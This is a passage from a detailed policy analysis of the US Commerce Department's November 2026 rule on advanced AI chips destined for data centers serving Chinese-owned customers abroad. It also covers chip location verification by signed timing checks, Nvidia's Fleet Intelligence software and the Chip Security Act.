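BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The new rule mostly avoids that issue by controlling the chips rather than the rental. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a company to have a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that will give a Chinese company direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power.

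Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

"Chinese company" is shorthand here for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies to these companies' data centers anywhere outside the United States. Chips going to the embargoed countries already needed a license, so the new control is aimed at data centers in places like Johor, Jakarta or Osaka. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the restriction as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

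BIS will review applications case by case. That is more lenient than its policy for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, whose applications it denies by default. A Shanghai company may therefore find it easier to get approval to rent 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur than to buy them for its subsidiary there.

A server maker can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign product. US export law normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

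### The "knowledge" test

The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. As elsewhere in US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable.

Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a Japanese cloud provider. If the provider has told the server maker that a Shanghai company will rent them all, the server maker needs a license. It probably also needs one if the provider told it nothing but its salesperson read about the contract in the provider's press release. If the server maker asked who the customer was and the provider gave it a convincing forged contract, the server maker probably did not break the rule. But the provider knew who the customer was and would need its own license before serving them.

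This arrangement seems fair because it puts the legal risk on the company that knows the truth. But it is hard to enforce if that company is a small cloud provider in a country where US investigators have no powers.

INF Tech's rental of 32 GB200 racks in Jakarta would now be a simple case, since the seller, Aivres, helped arrange it.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total, and a license is needed only above it. The formula for a single type of chip is:

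number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

For the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,830, the limit works out to 758 chips, or about 95 servers of eight. A GB200 chip has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so its limit is about 300 chips. A customer could rent four full racks, or 288 chips, and stay just below the limit, but a fifth rack would put it well over. For the older A100, the limit is about 2,400 chips.

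Three hundred GB200 chips would cost about $13 million at the price Indosat paid in Jakarta and draw a little over half a megawatt. This is small for the AI industry. In May 2025, BIS singled out data centers of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny, a threshold about 18 times as high.

INF Tech's 2,304 chips come to more than seven times the threshold. The Chinese developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives rented about 2,400 chips of an unnamed model. That rental was three times the threshold if the chips were H100s, or almost exactly at it if they were A100s.

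BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips to train advanced models, but a customer just below the limit could still train a fairly capable one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so 757 H100s running continuously could do the same training in about five months. But V3 is now two years old, and leading labs use tens of thousands of chips at a time, so the threshold is probably a bigger obstacle for Chinese labs trying to match them than for those willing to stay behind.

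TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one week uses 168,000 hours of chip time and is over the limit. One that rents 700 H100s for a year uses 6.1 million hours, 36 times as much, and is under it. A limit on chip-hours would track the size of a training run better, but sellers would find it harder to apply because they would have to predict how long each customer would stay.

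### Two sites and a parent in Shanghai

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud has one site in Johor and another near Kuala Lumpur. A Singapore company rents 400 H100s at each site. The Singapore company belongs to a Hong Kong holding company, which belongs to a group headquartered in Shanghai.

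The cloud has to follow the ownership chain to the top. The customer's Singapore address doesn't help it, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The cloud then adds up the chips:

- Johor: 400 × 15,830 = 6.3 million TPP
- Kuala Lumpur: 400 × 15,830 = 6.3 million TPP
- Both sites: 12.7 million TPP

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. If the provider runs them as one system, moving the customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips, the sites are probably linked and the arrangement needs a license. If it runs them separately, with no shared storage or scheduling, they probably aren't linked.

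The customer could also give up 50 of its 800 chips. The remaining 750 total 11.9 million TPP, so the cloud provider would not need a license under this part of the rule even if its sites were linked.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. This would still partly serve BIS's goals by making it harder to train large models. Training works best when chips can exchange data very quickly, so 400 chips at each of two unconnected sites are less useful for it than 800 in one building. The divided chips are nearly as good for answering users' questions, since each question needs only a few chips.

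BIS is less clear about how a cloud provider should count chips rented to several Chinese customers. Its explanation of the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a provider could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to the total, renting that many to each of just two companies would require one. Providers with several Chinese customers have good reason to ask BIS for clarification before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

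### Chips that are already installed

US export law treats a change in a product's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need its own license even if the product doesn't move. Suppose a cloud provider in Osaka buys 800 H100s for a Japanese bank, and the bank leaves two years later. If a subsidiary of a Shanghai group takes over the lease, the provider needs a license, even though the original sale was lawful and the servers are in the same racks. This applies even to a provider that bought its servers secondhand and had no part in the original export.

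A customer's ownership can change after it signs up. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up midway through a three-year contract, the start-up's ultimate parent is now in China, and nobody has to tell the cloud provider directly. The provider therefore has to recheck its customers' ownership from time to time.

Data centers that were serving large Chinese customers before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS would respond mainly by cutting off their future supply of chips.

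Hardware shipments already en route on November 19 have a shorter transition period and can finish by December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of that research firm's work.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which product or video to show next. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, many Chinese shopping and video apps would have needed licenses for the servers that run them abroad. BIS states the exemption directly after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that it also covers data centers already serving such customers.

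The same chips can run a recommender system or train a large language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, does both, and its recommender systems are among the world's largest. A cloud provider that rents ByteDance 2,000 H100s for recommendations can't tell from the contract whether ByteDance will spend two months of the year training a chatbot on them.

Patterns of use could provide some evidence. A recommender system is busiest when people are using the app, while a large training run normally runs thousands of chips at full power day and night for weeks. The cloud provider or its landlord could see this difference in electricity readings without looking at the customer's data. But companies also train their recommender systems, so steady power use would justify asking the customer about it but wouldn't prove anything by itself.

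### The five countries

The rule's second license requirement depends on where the chips are going. Since November 19, advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have needed a license, whoever the customers are. The 12,000,000 threshold doesn't apply here, so even small orders can need a license. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

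Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the seller reports the sale. The other part of the rule still applies to them, for example when an American cloud provider in Bangkok rents a large number of chips to a Chinese company.

The table shows how the requirements combine for an order of 1,000 H100s, assuming the seller knows who will use them.

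| Buyer and location | Customer | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Thai-owned cloud in Bangkok | A Thai bank | Yes, because of the country |
| American cloud in Bangkok | A Thai bank | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| American cloud in Bangkok | Subsidiary of a Shanghai group | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned cloud in Osaka | Subsidiary of a Shanghai group | Yes, because of the customer |
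| Chinese-owned cloud in Osaka | A Japanese bank | Yes, because of the owner |

If the Japanese-owned cloud ordered only 500 H100s for the Shanghai group's subsidiary and had no other Chinese customers, it would be below the threshold and wouldn't need a license.

### What a customer check can miss

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This is broader than the license test. A Chinese fund's 30% stake in a Singapore start-up does not make the start-up's ultimate parent Chinese, but the cloud provider is still supposed to find out about the stake. It might then learn that the fund also appoints most of the directors, in which case the official headquarters may not show who controls the start-up.

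A careful cloud provider would start with the company register, then look for evidence that the customer didn't supply, such as whose bank account the deposit came from, who, if anyone, guaranteed the lease, and where the engineers log in from. If a Malaysian start-up's bills are paid from Shanghai, the register entry is probably incomplete.

Front companies are still hard to catch. A provider that checked only the directors' passports would have approved the Malaysian company through which the hard-drive developer rented. The data center in that case had asked for the rental to go through a Malaysian company, so it already knew who the real customer was. Know-your-customer rules depend on providers wanting to identify their customers, or at least fearing the consequences of not doing so. A provider that gets most of its income from one Chinese tenant may prefer to risk those consequences.

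A customer can also spread its business over several clouds. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated clouds, it has 3,500 in total, more than four times the threshold, yet each cloud can truthfully report that the customer is below it. SemiAnalysis counted 209 clouds in 2025. Splitting rentals this way works poorly for one big training run, for the same reason that using two unconnected sites does, but much better for running a finished model or many small experiments. To detect it, BIS would have to collect and match customer lists from all the clouds, including customers below the threshold.

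Resale is the third gap. Suppose a cloud provider in Tokyo rents 2,000 H100s to a software company in Singapore, which rents them to a lab in Beijing. BIS wrote "direct or indirect" access into the rule, so it covers this arrangement. But the provider sees only the Singapore company, which may be a legitimate business with a good reputation. The provider could demand the names of that company's customers and the right to audit them. But resellers often treat their customer lists as trade secrets, and an honest one could refuse, fearing that the provider would approach its customers directly.

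Login records are limited evidence of who is using the service, because a user in Beijing can connect through a server in Singapore, or an employee of the Singapore company can log in on the lab's behalf.

The checks are still useful despite these gaps, because each way around them adds effort, delay or expense. A front company needs directors and a bank account, spreading training over five clouds makes it slower, and a reseller takes a margin. The large open leases, like Alibaba's deals with Megaspeed, are the easiest to stop, and they probably account for much of the rented computing power.

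### Objections to the November rule

Supporters in Congress see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The cloud industry objects mainly to the cost. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or canceled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The total combines delayed and canceled contracts, though a delayed contract may still go ahead once the license arrives. Some of the loss is also intended. If a Chinese lab cancels a lease of 5,000 chips because of the rule, BIS would count that as a success. The figure would be more useful if it separated Chinese customers from others, such as a Thai hospital whose cloud provider is waiting for a license.

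Chinese labs may also adapt in ways that weaken the effect. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train their models in China and run them abroad. Their rentals could then more easily stay under the threshold, because running a model can be split into small pieces and training usually can't. This would also increase demand for chips inside China, where the only way to get a B200 is to smuggle it in or buy one that was smuggled.

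Lawyers have focused on how the government made the rule, an "interim final rule" that takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. He adds that the rule came days after Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Commerce had been working on the rule before announcing it, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department push back on criticism.

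There was a good reason to issue the rule without advance notice. Chinese companies were already hurrying to reserve computing capacity abroad in early November, when the rule was only a rumor. Sixty days of public comment would have given them time to sign leases and cloud companies time to import the chips. This argument is weaker for details such as how to count several customers, because BIS could have tested those with a few cloud companies in private.

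BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS officials now have to answer exporters' questions about a text they didn't draft, and there will probably be many because the text is ambiguous.

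The rule's claims about earlier leases, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, could also discourage cloud providers from applying for licenses. To apply by February, a provider has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. If BIS thinks some of those leases were illegal from the start, it could use an honest application as evidence against the provider. BIS could remove this deterrent by promising not to penalize providers for past leases that they disclose in time.

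Host governments could also object to the lack of evidence against them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the higher risk of diversion. Public cases supply some of that evidence. Megaspeed's chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia, Aperia's servers went through Singapore and Malaysia, and Bloomberg's sources place Company-1 in Bangkok. None of these cases involves Brazil, so the US government either has unpublished evidence or is acting on a suspicion. Japan is not on the list, although Super Micro's alleged order for Megaspeed went through a Japanese front company.

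BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with consequences that could include import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A government in the region could fairly object that renting computers to a Chinese company is legal under its own law. Singapore has said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so it may be unclear what "tolerating" evasion means there. The US government answers, correctly, that it is free to decide who gets American technology and on what terms, but the policy will work much better if the local police want to help.

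A harder objection to answer, also from Bureaucracy Times, is that the rule does not establish how much diversion new licenses would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing license requirements. Sending servers from Thailand to China without a license was already a crime, and the people accused of doing it allegedly forged the papers they needed. They could also forge a license application. The new requirement allows earlier inspections, but BIS needs enough inspectors to carry them out and enough licensing staff to keep honest buyers from waiting months.

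The objection is much weaker for remote access, because most large leases to Chinese companies were legal and better enforcement could not have stopped them.

### Bills in Congress

The main bill on this subject is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it would expand BIS's authority to cover foreign persons' remote access to controlled items over the internet. The bill itself would not ban anything, so BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing power to cover.

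The bill and the November rule overlap, but the rule controls chips that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. If an American cloud provider buys 5,000 H100s for a data center in Virginia and rents them to a company in Shanghai, nobody has exported the chips, so the rule appears not to apply. The bill would let BIS control the rental directly, wherever the chips are. The customer checks that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have covered the Virginia data center too, but they would only have required the provider to identify its customer.

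A law would also be harder to undo than a rule. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration issued it, and a later administration could do the same to the November rule. A cloud company deciding whether to build a data center for Chinese customers would therefore take a law more seriously.

If Congress passes the bill, most doubts about BIS's power over remote access will disappear. If it fails, anyone challenging the rule can argue that Congress considered giving BIS this power and didn't. BIS would answer that its rule controls chips, which it has always been allowed to do. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Other members of Congress want to require chips that can report their location, which would help with smuggling but not with leases.

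## Chips that report where they are

With location verification, a chip that is switched on and connected to a network can provide evidence of its location every day, while an inspector sees it only on the day of the visit. In the version that Nvidia has built and Congress is considering, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply means the chip is nearby.

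Location reporting works well for confirming that a server is in Malaysia, but much less well for finding one shipped to Shanghai, because its operator there can keep it offline.

### How a delay limits the distance

The server that starts the check is called a landmark server, because its operator knows exactly where it is. It sends the chip a random number, called the challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature, a reply called attestation. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip and records how long the round trip took.

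The number has to be new each time, or someone could record a reply and play it back later from a computer close to the server. The chip has to sign its reply because any computer can answer an ordinary message quickly. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away that chip can be.

Signals in glass fiber travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and come back, so:

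distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip in that time, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore over fiber.

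Microwave links and some newer hollow fibers are faster than ordinary fiber, carrying signals at close to the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A cautious verifier would assume that a smuggler has such a link, which lowers the minimum for Shanghai to about 25 milliseconds.

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply over fiber | Fastest reply at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
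| Sedenak Tech Park, Malaysia | 60 km | 0.6 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 10 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 1,960 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

To rule out every Chinese province, however fast the signal travels, the reply has to reach Singapore in under 13 milliseconds. A reply from Jakarta can arrive in time if the cable is fairly direct. A reply from Bangkok can't over ordinary fiber, so a chip there would fail the test even if its owner reported its location honestly. Putting another landmark server in Bangkok solves this.

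### Added delay and winding cables

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't send it before the server's challenge arrives, so changing the timing can only make the chip look farther away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shanghai could appear to be in Brazil, but not in nearby Johor. A fast signed reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply reveals little about its location because the delay could be deliberate.

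A chip's reply also takes longer than the formula's minimum, even when nobody is cheating, because cables follow coastlines and sea routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Suppose a chip is 1,000 km from the server, but the cable between them is 1,800 km long and the equipment and signature add 2 milliseconds. The reply takes 20 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 2,000 km. Because congestion can only slow a reply, the server can send a hundred challenges and keep the fastest, but the delay from the longer cable route remains.

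A verifier can narrow down a chip's location by using typical network speeds to estimate its distance, instead of calculating the maximum distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine estimates from several landmark servers to find the region where a chip probably is. Estimates are easier to manipulate, though. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an operator could make a chip appear to be somewhere else by lengthening the delays with a roundabout route or shortening them with private high-speed lines.

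A private line that is faster than the typical internet connection makes a chip look closer than it is when distance is estimated from typical speeds. It can't defeat the strict limit, which is based on the speed of light. A verifier could therefore use estimates to decide which chips to ask about and accept only the strict limit as proof.

### Satellite positioning and network addresses

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is far more precise, often to within a few meters. But its signals are faint and rarely reach inside a data center, so the operator would need a rooftop antenna cabled to the server. The operator would then control the equipment that supplies the location. A GPS receiver also only receives signals, and a nearby transmitter can send it false ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to such spoofing as an unsolved problem for location features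 on chips.

Communication satellites could be used for timing in the same way as landmark servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that this would probably require antennas too, and that whoever ran the checks would have to pay for satellite services.

Network addresses are the easiest evidence of a chip's location to collect, but also the weakest. Every message over the internet carries an address that public databases link to a country. But the address belongs to the last computer that forwarded the message, which can be in Singapore while the chip is in Shanghai. Forwarding doesn't defeat a timed signature, because the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back.

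Timing is therefore the hardest of these methods to fake, but when everyone is honest it is also the least precise, except perhaps for network addresses. It is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to detect that a rack has moved from a data center in Johor to a warehouse across town.

### What the tests have shown

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a "rudimentary" working version of a location check for Nvidia's H100. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favor of location checks, also mentions an H100 demonstration. A demonstration shows that the chip can take part in such a check, but not how often the check gives the right answer across thousands of chips in real data centers.

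*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured round-trip times between a rented cloud server and probes at known locations, then drew a circle around each probe to mark how far away the server could be. The server's true location was inside the area where the circles overlapped. The timings ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world.

The experiment did not rule out the other two false locations. A false location is hard to rule out if it is close to the true site or if the nearby probes have slow connections, so the success rate would depend on where smugglers claimed their chips were. The experiment also tested only false claims, and an operator who tampers with the replies would be harder to deal with.

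One of the 169 probes that responded reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible because its registered location was far from the server. The location had probably been registered incorrectly, and the result was discarded because it conflicted with the rest. An enforcement agency would need to be surer that its landmark servers were reliable. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an adversary who gained control of one could falsify the measurements directly.

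Estimates of when the method could be ready have become more optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated its feasibility as high and its precision as relatively low, and gave a time frame of two to four years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald rated its effectiveness as high and included it among methods that could be in place in about a year.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

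Before releasing its location software, Nvidia privately demonstrated it as an update that customers could choose to install, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in" software for monitoring the health of a customer's chips. It became generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence.

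Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for everyone. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds based outside the United States to use the software. The announcement did not extend the requirement to American clouds or other kinds of buyers.

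The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia explains in its technical introduction that the agent collects readings on power, temperature, faults and network connections and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent also retrieves firmware measurements signed by each chip. Nvidia compares these with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, once a day or on demand. The agent can't change the customer's settings, and anyone can read its source code.

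Nvidia's introduction does not mention timing or give a margin of error for location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines the agent's readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is. These delays limit where the chip can be only if Nvidia times the chip's signed reply, because the delay of any other message from the agent limits only where the computer that sent it can be.

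The signed check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can be monitored but not attested. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the hardware, since engineers have built a prototype for the H100. Leaving out Hopper chips creates a large gap, because they are two of the three chip models in the March *Liaw* indictment.

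Coverage is also still low. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. Lambda and IREN, the early users Nvidia named, signed up when the service was voluntary, and companies that volunteer to have their chips tracked are probably the least likely to smuggle them.

The new requirement should reach riskier buyers, but that depends on who counts as a neocloud. Indosat, which bought the 32 racks in Jakarta, is a telecom company, and the alleged front company in Tampa was in real estate. Nvidia also depends on server makers to pass the requirement on to their customers, which is apparently where its ban on Megaspeed failed.

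Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt the software if it brought faster approvals (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worries that the company's honest customers in Malaysia, who have already passed background checks, now face another layer of compliance.

### When a chip doesn't answer

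A training run doesn't need an internet connection, so a smuggled server can work for years without responding to a location check. Location verification therefore rarely reveals where a smuggled chip is, but it can produce a list of chips that should be responding from Malaysia and aren't.

That list depends on a record of every chip sold. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that ties each chip to a declared site. Without one, nobody would notice that a chip had never responded.

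A chip can't report its location while it is packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, which was the stage at issue when Nvidia said it had found Megaspeed's missing hardware in warehouses. A legitimate buyer waiting for a building to get power would have thousands of chips that aren't reporting. One remedy is to require the buyer to show a chip to an inspector if it hasn't reported within, say, 60 days of delivery.

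Such a rule might have changed the Company-1 case. If the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 had reached Southeast Asia by mid-May, a 60-day deadline would have passed by mid-July. The rule wouldn't have kept those servers out of China, but Super Micro's auditors would have gone to the warehouse in August with a list of chips that had not reported, and the dummy servers that allegedly filled the warehouse could not have responded to a challenge.

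Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a cloud with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 500 of its chips had not reported for a month, hardware failure would be a poor explanation. A cut cable or a network fault could stop all 10,000 from reporting at once, but they should resume reporting together when it is repaired.

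A missing reply should therefore start an inquiry, with firmer steps if the answers are poor:

| What the server observes | Possible innocent reason | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| A few chips go silent | Repairs | Ask for the repair records |
| A whole site goes silent | Network or power failure | Ask the landlord, then wait a few days |
| Replies become much slower | Traffic takes a new route | Test from a second landmark server |
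| Chips never answer after delivery | The building isn't ready | Inspect the chips and hold new orders |
| Many chips stay silent without records | Few | Visit the site and tell BIS |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking timing first and following up on anomalies with video or on-site inspections. In one version, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This costs less than sending an inspector, but someone could stage the scene or substitute AI-generated video, so they rank it below an on-site inspection.

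They also propose asking the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check its identity and return it. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. This check would work well for a chip that isn't reporting its location. However, the embassy would need secure storage and trained staff, and the owner would probably have to send a whole rack tray to submit one Blackwell chip.

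The seller's strongest response is to hold further shipments until the buyer explains the silent chips, which needs no help from a foreign government.

Secret keys are another weak point, because if someone extracted a chip's key, a computer in Malaysia could answer in the chip's place. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the theft for every chip, unless a design flaw or a leak at the manufacturer exposed many keys at once. One possible backup, explored in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), is to recognize a chip by small physical differences as well as its key. A related problem is that the H100's protection against reinstalling earlier firmware was probably not secure enough, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, so some security features might need new chips.

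None of this detects remote access. The chips that INF Tech rented would have answered from Jakarta every day, with valid signatures.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill's original text (US House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips.

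Later versions allowed alternatives. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, July 2025) accepted periodic on-site audits, certifications by companies headquartered in the United States, or timing checks through a landmark server, and left room for other methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. It gave Commerce a year to require at least one mechanism of its choice for detecting illegal diversion.

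The first text required chips to carry a location feature, but under the March text Commerce could accept periodic server counts instead. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or come at short notice, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The alleged dummy servers at Company-1 support this objection.

The bill became part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it and two other export control bills to the defense bill. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, so the bill still appears to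 allow a choice between tracking technology and counting chips.

The negotiated text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and still needed final votes in both chambers, so it was not yet law. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

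The AI Overwatch Act, also in the package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make Commerce require licenses for remote access. If the legislation passes, it should settle much of the doubt about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule. The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

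A tracking requirement would take time to have much effect. With the one-year limit in the March version, Commerce could wait until December 2027. That version also applied to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers, so it would not affect a server that reached China in 2025.

### Objections to mandatory tracking

The chip industry's main complaint is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in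 writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

Foster's recollection is one side of an undocumented conversation. But Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use software that it presents as a way to verify where chips are, so it is hard to call location verification "infeasible" for Nvidia's newest chips. "Untested" is fairer, since there is little public evidence of how the software performs against someone trying to deceive it.

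The association also objects to the cost, and warns in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that rushed legislation could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The higher annual figure would buy about 280 GB300 chips at the price Megaspeed paid. These estimates exclude the cost of staff to investigate chips that don't report, which could easily be larger. GeoComply, which verifies locations for online businesses, signed a letter supporting the bill, but it could profit from a mandate.

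Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any program that communicates with an outside server adds some risk, and a flaw in firmware shared by a million chips would be worse than a flaw in one company's software. Nvidia reduces the risk by publishing the agent's source code and preventing it from changing settings. Commerce could also accept audits from operators that can't connect their chips to the internet, such as defense laboratories.

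Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the law as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The passage doesn't forbid either one, and a clear ban would answer the objection better.

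China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that would give the United States access, The Decoder reports. Nvidia firmly denies that they do. A Chinese company that buys H200s under a US license, or a government in Southeast Asia, may dislike having its chips send daily reports to an American company, even though a disclosed location check is not a backdoor in the usual sense of a hidden way to access or control a system. But if Chinese buyers of smuggled chips became wary of connecting them, supporters of the bill would count that as a benefit.

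The privacy objection depends on how much data the check collects. To locate a chip, a server needs the chip's identity, a fresh signature and the time of the reply. Fleet Intelligence also gathers power use and other readings, which could reveal how busy a cloud is and perhaps what kind of work its customers are doing. Commerce could receive only the chip's identity and location. Some customers might want that information too, since *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that location checks could help them confirm that their data stays in the country the law requires.

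## Public records and estimates of how many chips are missing

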